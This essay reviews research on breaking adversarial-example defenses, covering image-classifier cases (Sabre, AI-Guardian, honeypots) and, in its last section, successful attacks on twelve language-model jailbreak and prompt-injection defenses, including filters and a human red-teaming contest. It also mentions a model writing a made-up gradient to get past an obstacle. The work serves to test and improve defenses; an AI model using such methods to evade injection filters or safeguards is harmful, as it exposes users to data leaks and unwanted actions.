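With this attack, Bryniarski and colleagues reduced four protected classifiers to 0% accuracy, and the detectors did worse than random guessing. One of the four defenses, Honeypot, plants deliberate weaknesses in a network so that attackers will exploit them and be detected. Its creators had reported a 2% attack success rate. The new attack succeeded every time within the same budget, and the creators confirmed that the altered images evaded their detector. Another of the four defenses had appeared at Euro S&P, which had rejected the attack on defensive distillation in 2016.

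In 2022, ICLR accepted as a poster a paper by Bryniarski and colleagues that broke four detectors. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper had broken ten but appeared at a workshop. The later paper may have done better because its method applies to any detector with usable gradients and takes only a few lines of code. But its four targets had also all passed peer review, while most of the earlier ten had not. Other researchers did reuse the method. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) presents the method's update rule among the attacks that a better detector has to withstand.

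Two papers at NeurIPS 2022 examined the attacks themselves. The stated purpose of *Indicators of Attack Failure*, which dates from 2021, was to supply the automatic debugging tools that written guidelines lacked. It classifies the ways an attack can fail and gives a test for each. For example, PGD might find an adversarial image at step 60, keep going, and end at step 100 with an image that the model classifies correctly. Many programs returned only the last image, so they counted a successful attack as a failure. The PGD code in the four most-used Python libraries for adversarial attacks had this flaw. AutoAttack had a related flaw, which matters when researchers use images made for one model to attack another.

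*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann et al., 2022) proposed a test that reviewers could demand. It modifies a defended network so that any correct attack must succeed. An attack that fails on the modified network is too weak to show whether the original is robust. For 11 of 13 published defenses, the attacks in the original papers failed this test, while stronger attacks that had broken those defenses passed it. Like an attack paper, this paper criticises published evaluations, but readers can also use its test on a defense that nobody has broken yet.

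Leading conferences accepted all of these papers, so this sample can't show how often such papers are rejected. A comparison would also need rejected papers and their reviews, covering both papers that present tools and papers that only list failures. These cases show only that a paper that breaks defenses and offers a reusable method can be accepted, even when the method is simple.

### Can language models break defenses unaided?

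AutoAttack automates the search for adversarial images, but a person still has to adapt it to an unusual defense. Carlini, Tramèr and three colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* in 2025 to measure whether a language model could do this adaptation. The model gets a defense's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to write a program that alters the images. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

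To collect the defenses, the team started with more than 600,000 papers from the past ten years and narrowed them down, partly by machine and partly by hand, to 211 varied defenses with public code. Most of the code still didn't work after a few hours of effort, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. That left 46 papers with 51 implementations. The team also added 24 real defenses from an online course, rewritten to make them easy to study.

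General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The team then wrote an agent that guides a language model through four stages:

1. Get the defended model to classify an image.
2. Make the whole computation differentiable, so that it has gradients.
3. Try a single step along the gradient to see whether it helps.
4. Extend this to a full attack with many steps.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at first the best model on the real defenses, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. It often got stuck on defenses that do something complicated to the image in ordinary Python code. In one case, a model handled a step that had no gradient by writing a made-up one that returned the sum of the pixels. When gradients existed but pointed the wrong way, the models never found a fix, although researchers had published several since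 2018. Even giving a model the paper that had broken the defense didn't help much.

These are the main results, from the first version and from the one that ICML published:

| Attacker | Teaching versions broken | Real code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

(The first version also gives 17% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real code, but the published abstract keeps the lower figure.)

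The gap between the last two columns comes mainly from the code. The teaching versions contain the same kinds of defense in cleaner code. Old code was a particular problem. No model in the first version broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old edition of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that edition. A defense could therefore survive an automated attack just because its code was old, and that wouldn't be evidence that it is robust.

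The newest model in the published results is Claude Opus 4, from 2025, and the team's public attack logs stop at the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Language models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so 37% is probably too low for the best systems of 2026. The team suggested a similar benchmark for jailbreak defenses, which have no equivalent test, as future work.

ICML chose the paper for an oral presentation in 2025. Reviewers again rewarded work on breaking defenses, although this paper used the task of breaking them to measure the ability of language models.

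### What is novel about a cheap break

The team thought the task suited language models because, they wrote, the academic community typically doesn't regard a break of any one defense as a "research contribution". They added that published attack papers tend to present new kinds of failure that affect eight, ten or thirteen defenses at once. Several of them had written those papers, so they knew what reviewers expected. But this is their impression, and they offer no data on how reviewers treated papers about a single defense.

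Automation is likely to make that standard stricter. An attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 51 cents per defense, and six of 51 attempts succeeded, so each broken defense cost a little over four dollars. Earlier attack papers surely earned some of their credit for the labour of rebuilding and attacking other people's systems. If a program can do that overnight, a reviewer can reasonably ask why the defense's developers didn't run it themselves, as reviewers already can with AutoAttack.

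Researchers still have to check automated breaks. The team warned that a successful attack in their benchmark is not a definitive break, because they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defenses. The 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning had this kind of error, and a correction took about two years to appear. A paper that reported 200 automated breaks would need to show that each one worked against the real defense. Asking every defense's creators to confirm the result, as Tramèr and colleagues did for thirteen defenses, would be slow.

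If attacks took little effort, a paper could also use a program to attack every defense from several years of conferences, rather than a hand-picked set, and estimate what share fails and how that share changes over time. The estimate would be novel even though the individual breaks would not be. The obstacle for now is that most of the defenses' code doesn't run.

### Dummy classes and a new method in 2026

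*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a break presented when a standard test already existed. It attacks image defenses that give a classifier extra outputs. A network that recognises ten kinds of object gets twenty outputs, one real and one dummy for each kind. The network is trained to label an ordinary picture of a cat "cat" and an adversarial one "dummy cat". In use, the system reports both as "cat".

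AutoAttack looks for an image whose correct class no longer has the highest logit:

$$z_y < \max_{i\neq y} z_i$$

With $K$ real classes, the dummy for class $y$ is number $y+K$. Suppose an altered cat has logits of 4 for "cat", 6 for "dummy cat" and 3 for "dog". The condition is satisfied, because 6 is more than 4, but the system still answers "cat". A real success requires some other class to beat both:

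$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K}) < \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i$$

AutoAttack tends to push images towards the dummy class, since the network has learned to send adversarial images there. Yu and colleagues' attack lowers the scores for "cat" and "dummy cat" together, adjusting the weight on each as it runs. On CIFAR-10, a leading defense of this kind kept 58.6% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 29.5% under their attack, which is still far better than no defense. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the defense has none of the three features that RobustBench excludes, so the rules would not have kept it out.

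Yu and colleagues present their attack as "a novel evaluation method" and a more reliable benchmark, though in an earlier year this might have been a short paper about one broken defense. They list their explanation of AutoAttack's failure and the new attack as contributions ahead of the lower score. They criticise adaptive attacks for requiring manual effort and insight for each new defense, but their own attack is also adaptive, since it is designed around dummy classes and is no use on models without them.

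The general idea is also familiar. Carlini and Wagner rewrote the loss in 2017 so that an attack had to fool a detector as well as a classifier, and several of the thirteen breaks in 2020 came from noticing that the original test had pursued the wrong goal. The particular loss could be new. A sceptical reviewer might suggest merging each real class with its dummy and running an existing attack on the result, but Yu and colleagues write that attacking the combined output as a single entity is not enough. Much of their claim to a new method depends on this point, because if the merged version worked nearly as well, the paper's main contribution would be pointing out that AutoAttack had been optimizing the wrong objective.

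Even then, the result would matter to anyone who chooses defenses by their AutoAttack scores. Yu and colleagues say that these defenses strategically exploit the standard test. They don't show that anyone intended this, and they say the dummy classes were meant to relax the requirement that a network give an altered image exactly the same label as the original. A defense can end up fitted to a test without anyone trying to cheat, especially when thousands of researchers use the same test to measure their progress.

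## Breaks of a single defense, posted without peer review

Unlike the attack on dummy classes, many breaks of a single defense introduce no new method, and researchers often post them online without submitting them to a conference. Carlini (2020), in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, described his own routine as "write a short paper, stick it on arXiv, and then move on" (arXiv is a public server that hosts papers without peer review). Such papers have no reviews to examine, but the defenses they break have usually been reviewed, so these cases show which flawed defenses reviewers accepted and what happened after someone broke them.

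The best documented case is Sabre, a defense that the security conference IEEE S&P accepted for 2024. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed filtering the noise out of an input and reconstructing it before a model classifies it. On 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reported that changing one line of the defense's evaluation code reduced its accuracy to 0%. Carlini posted an essay the same day about the story behind the paper.

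### An accuracy that no classifier can reach

Carlini (2024) writes in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the Sabre paper claimed over 60% accuracy on the MNIST digits against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Against such an attacker, no ten-class model can score more than about 10%.

To see why, take an image in which every pixel is exactly 0.5, a plain grey square. Every pixel $x_j$ of every possible image satisfies

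$$|x_j - 0.5| \le 0.5$$

so the attacker can turn any digit into the grey square without going over budget. The model then receives the same input whether the original was a three or an eight. Let $q_c$ be the share of test images that show digit $c$, and $p_c$ the probability that the model answers $c$ when it sees the grey square. Its accuracy is

$$\sum_{c} p_c\, q_c \;\le\; \max_c q_c \;\approx\; \frac{1}{10}$$

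A classifier shown the grey square can do no better than always answer with the most common digit. This limits its accuracy to slightly above 10%, because the ten digits aren't quite equally common in MNIST. The limit applies to any architecture and training method, including models that answer at random. Only a system that is allowed to refuse to answer can avoid it, since it could then reject the grey square.

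On a test set of 10,000 digits, a score of 60% means that the attack failed on 6,000 images. The grey square would have fooled the model on at least about 5,000 of those, and making it takes no skill or access to the model.

MNIST papers normally use a budget of 0.3, and an impossible score at 0.5 doesn't by itself prove that the score at 0.3 is wrong. But if an attack misses thousands of easy successes at 0.5, its failures at 0.3 are poor evidence of robustness.

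The 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* had already made the argument in a sentence, and one of the thirteen defenses broken in 2020 had failed the same check. Carlini and colleagues also note that on MNIST, the median Euclidean distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a defense can't plausibly force attackers to make larger changes than that.

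### More accurate under attack than without one

The Sabre paper contained a second warning sign. In one row of its results, for a set of recorded spoken commands, the defended model was more accurate under attack (94%) than on unaltered inputs (83%).

An attacker can leave an input unchanged, so accuracy under the best possible attack can't be higher than ordinary accuracy. According to Carlini, Diallo and Patras replied that their defense had raised the accuracy by removing noise from the input. Carlini answered that in that case an "attack" that returns its input unchanged would be stronger than the ones they had used.

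The reply may well correctly explain why the model scored 94%, but it doesn't help the robustness claim, because it implies that the attacks made the recordings easier to classify. If the evaluation had scored each recording separately and counted "no change" as one of the attacks, the result could not have exceeded 83%.

### One line of code, and then another

Carlini traced the misleading scores to a bug in the evaluation code. To attack the defense, the code had to compute gradients through Sabre's filtering step, and it used BPDA, a 2018 technique that substitutes an approximate derivative when a step's real derivative is useless. Sabre's filter had a usable derivative, so the approximation only made the gradient worse, which stalled the attack and made the defense look strong. When Carlini deleted the BPDA wrapper from one line, accuracy fell to 0%.

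Carlini told the authors, who said that their first public code release had been incomplete and released a new version, which added a component that rounds the input. Rounding does have a useless derivative, so this time the attack needed BPDA, which the new evaluation left out. Carlini added BPDA, again by changing one line, and broke the defense a second time.

The rounding code he reprints suggests why the authors might have believed in the fix. The number of decimal places it keeps appears to depend on the perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.3, it keeps none, so every pixel becomes 0 or 1. This gives real protection on MNIST, because handwritten digits are mostly pure black and white already, and a black pixel that an attacker has raised to 0.3 goes back to black. At 0.031, the usual budget for CIFAR-10's colour photographs, the code keeps one decimal place. A value of 0.54 then becomes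 0.5, but if an attacker nudges it to 0.56, it becomes 0.6, so the rounding turns a change of 0.02 into a change of 0.1.

The authors next replied that the fix needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini asked for the code, a description, or the place in the paper that mentioned it. He writes that he sent six emails over six weeks and received none of these, then approached the conference's program chairs, who couldn't get the information either after several exchanges. He then published.

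The code arrived in late May, after the conference, with about 300 lines changed. Carlini broke the defense by commenting out one line. He added this third break to the essay only because he had promised to, and wrote that there was nothing new to learn from it.

According to Carlini, the authors defended leaving the new components out of the paper by saying that a conference paper has limited space and that these details weren't fundamental to the method. He considers this self-contradictory. If the defense needs the new component, the paper should have described it, and if it doesn't, the defense as published is insecure. More charitably, the authors may have thought of the rounding as routine preprocessing and not realised how much depended on it, and code released in a hurry is often incomplete. That would make the omission an honest mistake, but the published claim would still be wrong,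 and each later version failed as well.

Only one side has described the emails and the program chairs at length, and only Carlini has described the 2016 rejection. The technical part doesn't depend on anyone's memory, because the essay prints the first two code changes in full and anyone with the repository can try them.

### AI-Guardian, accepted a year earlier

IEEE S&P had accepted a similar paper in 2023, proposing a defense called AI-Guardian. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) broke the defense that summer.

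AI-Guardian depends on a secret. The defender picks a mask $M$, which says which pixels to keep, a pattern $Z$ to paste over the others, and a permutation $P$, which shuffles the ten labels. The network $f$ learns to give ordinary images their ordinary label $y$ and images carrying the pattern the shuffled one:

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(t(x)) = P(y), \qquad t(x) = M\cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z$$

To classify an image, the defended system pastes in the pattern, runs the network and undoes the shuffle. Attackers may study $f$ freely, send images to the defended system and read its scores, but they don't know the three secrets, so an image that fools $f$ alone should fail against the whole system. The AI-Guardian paper argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to steal the pattern.

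Carlini recovered all three secrets without hacking anything:

1. He sent the defended system a black image, then 784 images with a single lit pixel each, one for every position in an MNIST picture. Where the lit pixel made no difference to the output, the pattern must cover it, and this gave him the mask.
2. For every pair of digits, he spent ten steps looking for one change to the public network's input that would turn the first digit into the second. For each digit one target was much easier than the rest. It was the shuffled label, because training had taught the network to make exactly that switch.
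3. With the mask and the permutation known, he adjusted a guess at the pattern until his own copy gave the same scores as the real system. This needs about 78 images, and he could reuse those from the first step.

The method recovered every secret perfectly on all 100 models he trained as a test. On the models that AI-Guardian's authors had released, he could force a label of his choice 92% of the time with a budget of 0.25, and accuracy fell to 0%. The claimed figure had been 98%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the remaining robustness as 8%, apparently counting the forced labels that failed.)

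Again, the published results contained impossible numbers. One plot showed attacks succeeding only about 30% of the time with a budget that let them change each pixel by 2 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 1 is enough to turn any picture into any other. On MNIST, one attack succeeded 20% of the time with a budget of 0.75 but less than 10% with a budget of 1.0. The paper also claimed that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of a picture would succeed less than 15% of the time. Carlini acknowledged in 2023 that this was not strictly impossible, but it nearly is on MNIST, where almost every digit lies entirely inside that central area. The attacker can paste the same centre into every picture, which leaves the model no way to tell those digits apart.

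By contrast, the AI-Guardian team shared their code, discussed the defense with Carlini, commented on his draft and acknowledged that the attack worked.

Carlini had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, write all of the attack code from his instructions, and the paper is as much about that experiment as about AI-Guardian. He says he could have written the code faster himself, and that the break "did not require new ideas". He also thanks a colleague for suggesting the framing. The experiment made a more interesting paper out of a break that was routine by his standards, but he still posted it as a preprint.

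### Where single breaks end up

Earlier cases followed much the same course:

| Defense | Where it appeared | What the break showed | Form of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Deflection | CVPR 2018 | 0% accuracy | Short note, also at a workshop |
| High-level representation guided denoiser | CVPR 2018 | 0% accuracy | The same note |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Preprint, 2018 | 27.9% claimed, 0.6% measured | Short note |
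| Honeypots | CCS 2020 | Detector far worse than chance | Short note and a screen recording |
| AI-Guardian | IEEE S&P 2023 | 98% claimed, 0% measured | Preprint |
| Sabre | IEEE S&P 2024 | 0% accuracy | Preprint and an essay |

Athalye and Carlini's note on the two CVPR defenses is barely two pages long. The first defense replaces random pixels with their neighbours and then smooths the image, and BPDA was enough to break it. The second cleans the image with a neural network, and unmodified PGD broke it. Athalye and Carlini used a budget of 4/255, smaller than the original papers allowed. The 2020 NeurIPS paper on thirteen defenses cites the note as a contribution to a workshop on privacy and security in computer vision.

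The note also records a disagreement about what counts as a break. The second defense's creators had written that the attacks in their paper were "oblivious", meaning that the attacker doesn't know a defense is present. Athalye and Carlini replied that security against such an attacker is useless in practice. Carlini and Wagner had defined the category in 2017 only to show that some defenses failed even against attackers unaware of them. A year after the note, in the guide, Carlini and Athalye themselves endorsed the rule that an attack must stay within the defense's threat model, and by that rule the creators had a point. The note did not disprove their narrow claim, but it showed readers that a defense presented at a leading conference as working in a "white-box" setting offered no protection against an attacker who had read the paper.

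The dispute over adversarial logit pairing was about which model to test. The defense trains a network to give similar scores to an image and to its altered version. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) claimed the best accuracy yet on ImageNet under both white-box and black-box attack. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) started from the creators' evaluation code and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, they reduced accuracy to 0.6% and could force a randomly chosen label 98.6% of the time. Their plots suggest that the training had made the loss bumpier near each image, which slowed the attack without stopping it.

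The defense's creators accepted this result but said that their published figures came from other models, which they hadn't released and were investigating when Engstrom and colleagues posted the note. Two of the three creators, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, contributed to the 2019 guide, which tells defense authors to release the same model that they evaluated. The defense was itself a preprint, so the note at least wasn't challenging a paper published in conference proceedings.

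Carlini filmed himself breaking the honeypot defense to dispel what he called the myth that breaking defenses is "black magic". The recording starts when he first opens the code and lasts about two and a half hours. The defense is a detector, and he measured how often it scored an altered image as more suspicious than an ordinary one. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance. He had reproduced the original paper's results after 44 minutes. After 72 minutes the detector was at 0.40, and by the end it was at 0.017, meaning it nearly always scored the ordinary image as more suspicious. The video came out in September 2020, two months before the defense was due to appear at CCS, a leading security conference.

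Posting without peer review suits this kind of result in some ways. A large conference would have taken months to accept the attacks on the honeypot defense or Sabre, and both defenses would have been in print by then. Researchers who post these breaks also tend to agree with the likely objection that their attacks are not novel. Athalye and Carlini call their methods a direct application of existing techniques, and in the 2024 essay Carlini describes his first attack on Sabre as "entirely uninteresting".

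Two of these breaks also appeared in peer-reviewed papers, as examples of a general method. Uesato and colleagues had included the CVPR denoiser among the defenses they broke in their 2018 ICML paper, and Bryniarski and colleagues used the honeypot defense to demonstrate the detector attack that ICLR accepted in 2022. Reviewers apparently accepted each break as evidence for a new technique, though the researchers who posted it separately hadn't thought it enough for a conference paper.

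Conferences can also present a critique as a poster, as IEEE S&P did in 2019 with Carlini's *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*. The poster criticized a paper at the same conference that had compared many attacks and defenses. Carlini argued that the paper tested each defense with attacks made for undefended models and implemented some methods incorrectly. Attendees could see the paper and the critique in the same week, though a poster carries much less weight than a paper.

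### Why the checks go unused

Reviewers could have noticed the problems with Sabre or AI-Guardian without running any code, by checking whether the right-hand edge of a plot was possible. Carlini says that the reviewers were either incapable of doing the job or too overworked to do it properly, and adds that they are volunteers who often get a stack of papers just after finishing their own. His main guess is that people underestimate how hard adversarial examples are to solve. If someone from outside the field submitted a proof that P = NP, which would settle a famous open question in computer science, even a reviewer who knew no theory would call in an expert, but reviewers are less wary of a claim to have solved adversarial examples.

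This seems plausible for a security conference, where the program ranges from cryptography to hardware and few reviewers specialise in adversarial examples. But it is a guess, as he says himself. The reviewers' discussions of both papers are private, so outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer raised the impossible figures and was talked out of the objection, or whether no reviewer checked them.

The 2019 guide was meant to help such reviewers. Its authors hoped that readers and reviewers, as well as people building defenses, would use it to find gaps in an evaluation. The checks it offers differ greatly in what they cost. Some need only the paper:

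- Does the attack succeed more often as the budget grows, and does accuracy eventually fall to the level of guessing?
- Do attacks that take many steps beat those that take one?
- Does the paper state what the attacker knows and wants?
- If the defense relies on a secret, can the defender replace it easily, and have the authors shown that nobody can extract it by sending queries?

AI-Guardian failed the first and last of these. Other checks take experiments, which a reviewer can ask for but can't realistically run. One is to double the number of attack steps and see whether more attacks succeed, as they did against adversarial logit pairing. Another is to remove the defense's protective parts and confirm that the attack then works. Carlini and colleagues mention that in the 2018 study of ICLR defenses, re-implementing the defenses took five times as long as attacking them. The checks that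 need no experiments are therefore the important ones for a reviewer.

The guide also calls its checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. It says that a worthless defense could pass every item and that some of the strongest known defenses don't. It asks people not to follow the list mindlessly.

Some defense authors have treated the guide as a form to fill in. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the common flaws one at a time in an appendix written after the guide came out. Next to the instruction to state a precise threat model, the authors wrote that their method has no detector, no denoiser and no masked gradients, which describes the defense but says little about what an attacker knows or wants. Next to the advice on randomized defenses, they wrote "We are not." Still, the appendix lists varied tests, including a random search, a black-box attack and an attack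 designed for this particular model. A reviewer who read the answers, rather than just counting them, could learn more from this appendix than from a paper without one.

In the essay, Carlini says he has broken more than 30 published defenses and is surprised that he still has to. He thinks hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could do the same work. To encourage them, he offered dinner to anyone who breaks a defense accepted at one of four top security conferences before he does. He left out machine-learning conferences because they accept too many defenses. The dinner is mostly a joke as an incentive, but researchers have little else to gain from a correct but unoriginal attack. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, he gave a more serious reason for publishing easy breaks. He argued that the people who know how easy it is to break defenses won't write papers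 about it, so everyone else keeps believing it's hard.

### Correcting the record

Sabre was presented as planned on the second day of the conference, two weeks after Carlini published his first two breaks, and Diallo and Patras's paper is in the proceedings at pages 2901 to 2919. AI-Guardian and the honeypot defense are also in the proceedings of their own conferences. A reader who finds any of these papers through a bibliography has to search separately for the attack, and has to know that an unrefereed preprint might overturn a refereed paper.

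The guide says that if a defense claimed 99% accuracy and somebody else reduced it to 80%, later authors should report 80%, because "the original result is wrong". It adds that many defenses build on earlier ones that attackers had already broken completely.

It is hard to say how often authors ignore such breaks. Defensive distillation and one of Tramèr's own defenses both kept some of their reputation after stronger attacks had appeared. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, repeats the argument that logit pairing may be less robust than ordinary adversarial training because its training objective differs. This understates the weakness of a defense whose measured accuracy was 0.6%. The review also reports, as a surprising success, that a simpler variant that pairs only unaltered images "yields significant robustness improvements". These are scattered observations,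 and a proper answer would require counting the citations of broken defenses and sorting them by what the citing authors knew.

Readers also have some reason to doubt posted breaks. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* examined a 2024 attack by Zhang and others on an image defense. The attack was supposed to change no colour value by more than 8/255, but a flaw in the code let it make changes up to 20 times as large. With the limit enforced, the defense kept some of its robustness. The Sabre case also involved a bug, though in the defense, and was also corrected in a short note. A referee might have caught the flaw in the attack by asking for the altered images and checking how far each was from its original. Anyone relying on the defense now has to compare the paper, the attack and the reply, and decide alone which to believe.

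## Attacks on language-model jailbreak defenses

Developers have tried to protect language models from hostile text since about the time of GPT-3.5, and their defenses have fared much like those for image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported breaking twelve of these defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The paper's 14 authors, most of them at AI companies, include Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken thirteen image defenses in 2020.

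In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in an email, file or web page that the model reads for the user, so that the model leaks data or sends messages the user never asked for. The paper's full title mentions both attacks, but Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the twelve defenses against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection.

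### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Three of the defenses rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a prompt automatically optimised to block harmful requests. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate classifiers that detect signs of an attack.

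The remaining two defenses depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and flags the text if the model doesn't return the key. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model tries to take the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the untrusted text.

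At least four of the twelve defenses had passed peer review, at NeurIPS (Circuit Breakers), ICML (MELON), the language-processing conference ACL (PIGuard) and IEEE S&P (Data Sentinel). In three successive years, IEEE S&P accepted a defense that others later broke: AI-Guardian in 2023, Sabre in 2024 and Data Sentinel in 2025. But the twelve also include a commercial product and a technique described on a web page, whereas all thirteen defenses in the 2020 paper had passed review at a leading conference. The new failures are therefore better evidence of how people test defenses than of how reviewers judge them.

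Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: a gradient method, a model trained by reinforcement learning, an automated search in which a language model proposes and revises attempts, and attempts by people. For each defense, they chose whatever they thought most likely to work. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take.

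Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. Attacks succeeded against Circuit Breakers in 100% of attempts on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and against StruQ in every case tested. The MetaSecAlign paper had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the search attack reached 96%. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that its detector missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues evaded the detector every time while switching the protected model to a task they chose, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy.

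They tested the other seven on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as a calendar or a chat service and comes across planted instructions along the way. AgentDojo has its own fixed attack, a template that stays the same whatever the defense. These are the success rates for that template and for the automated search, along with how often the defended model still did its ordinary work:

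| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks done, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
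| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of these defenses. A new defense tested on that model with that attack would therefore get a perfect score whether or not it worked.

The same problem affects one of the paper's own comparisons. Nasr and colleagues write that the fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, compared with more than 95% for their search. In their detailed results, the 1% comes from Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign, whose model resisted the fixed attack 95% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. The search did break the combination, succeeding 99% of the time, but Spotlighting appears to have provided little robustness of its own.

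GPT-5 Mini held up better than the other models. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break it too, but they didn't run that experiment. They also conclude the two wording defenses add no robustness, which doesn't fit the drop from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. With about 80 scenarios, a 28-point gap is probably more than sampling noise, although they say single runs of the search vary a lot. On the other three models, Spotlighting made no useful difference.

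Their remark that all the filters substantially reduce a model's usefulness is also too broad. Protect AI and PIGuard nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, while PromptGuard reduced it by about two percentage points.

Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix their plan of action before reading any untrusted text, such as CaMeL, which five of the 14 authors had helped to design. They explain that an attack on such systems is bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and add that the systems suit only some tasks and make a model less useful. The failure of all 12 tested defenses therefore doesn't mean that no known defense works. The 2018 study of ICLR defenses similarly left out those with mathematical proofs.

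The paper attacks two defenses connected to its own authors' work. Chawin Sitawarin is also an author of StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff wrote the web page the paper cites for Prompt Sandwiching.

### Five hundred human attackers

People had little to contribute to attacks on image classifiers once the attack code was running, because gradient descent finds harmful pixel patterns far better than anyone could by hand. They can contribute more to attacks on language models. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants tried to plant instructions in AgentDojo that a model would follow. The competition covered five defenses and ten models. Participants saw what the model did with each attempt but weren't told that a defense might be present.

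The attackers beat every challenge. The organisers collected 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, 69 on MELON, and 123 on the filters under the strictest setting.

The people and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries. This comparison favours the people because a success by any of several hundred participants counts, while the search gets only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is good evidence that automated attacks miss weaknesses a crowd will find, but weaker evidence that a typical expert outperforms them.

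The share of individual submissions that succeeded was usually low, and often higher with a defense than without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it was 9.3% with no defense and 23.8% with PromptGuard. People chose which challenges to work on and how hard to try, and those who had found a successful text often submitted shorter versions of it, because prizes went to the shortest. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that PromptGuard helped the attackers. MELON was the only one of the five defenses that mostly lowered the rate, so it made attacks harder even though people broke it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, the rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4%.

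### Worse than a decade ago?

Nasr and colleagues claim that the testing of language-model defenses is "strictly *worse*" than testing in adversarial machine learning was ten years earlier. They say most authors either reuse a fixed list of old attacks or run a generic automated attack such as GCG, with little compute and without adapting it to the defense.

They don't count how many defense papers do this, and earlier papers set a very low standard. According to Tramèr's 2020 tally, none of the ten image detectors broken in 2017 had originally been tested against an adaptive attack. The Data Sentinel paper at least included tests against some simple adaptive attacks.

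The claim is more convincing for the fixed lists of attack strings. When Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation in 2015, their attack was poorly suited to the defense, but it did use the defended network to compute new changes for each image. An attack string from a public list was written for another model, possibly one no longer in use, and isn't adapted to the defense at all.

Automated attacks on text are also less reliable than PGD is on images. In 2018, a team that ran an unsuitable version of PGD could often fix it by changing a line or two of code. Testing a language model thoroughly may require a large search, a specially trained attacker or a competition, so a team can follow the published advice fairly well and still miss an attack.

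### Known techniques at a security conference

The authors acknowledge that the paper proposes no fundamentally new attack. They argue that existing ideas, applied carefully and adapted to each defense, are enough to expose the weaknesses. Tramèr and Carlini made the same argument to NeurIPS reviewers in 2020. The newer paper also describes the four kinds of attacker as versions of one general loop, a framework that readers can reuse, though the authors present it as a summary of what successful attacks already had in common.

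Nasr and colleagues published the paper at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference. The conference's page for the paper has no reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer objected to its novelty or what overcame the objection. A security conference suited the paper because they conclude that testing language-model defenses has more in common with computer security, where experts tailor each attack to its target, than with research on adversarial images.

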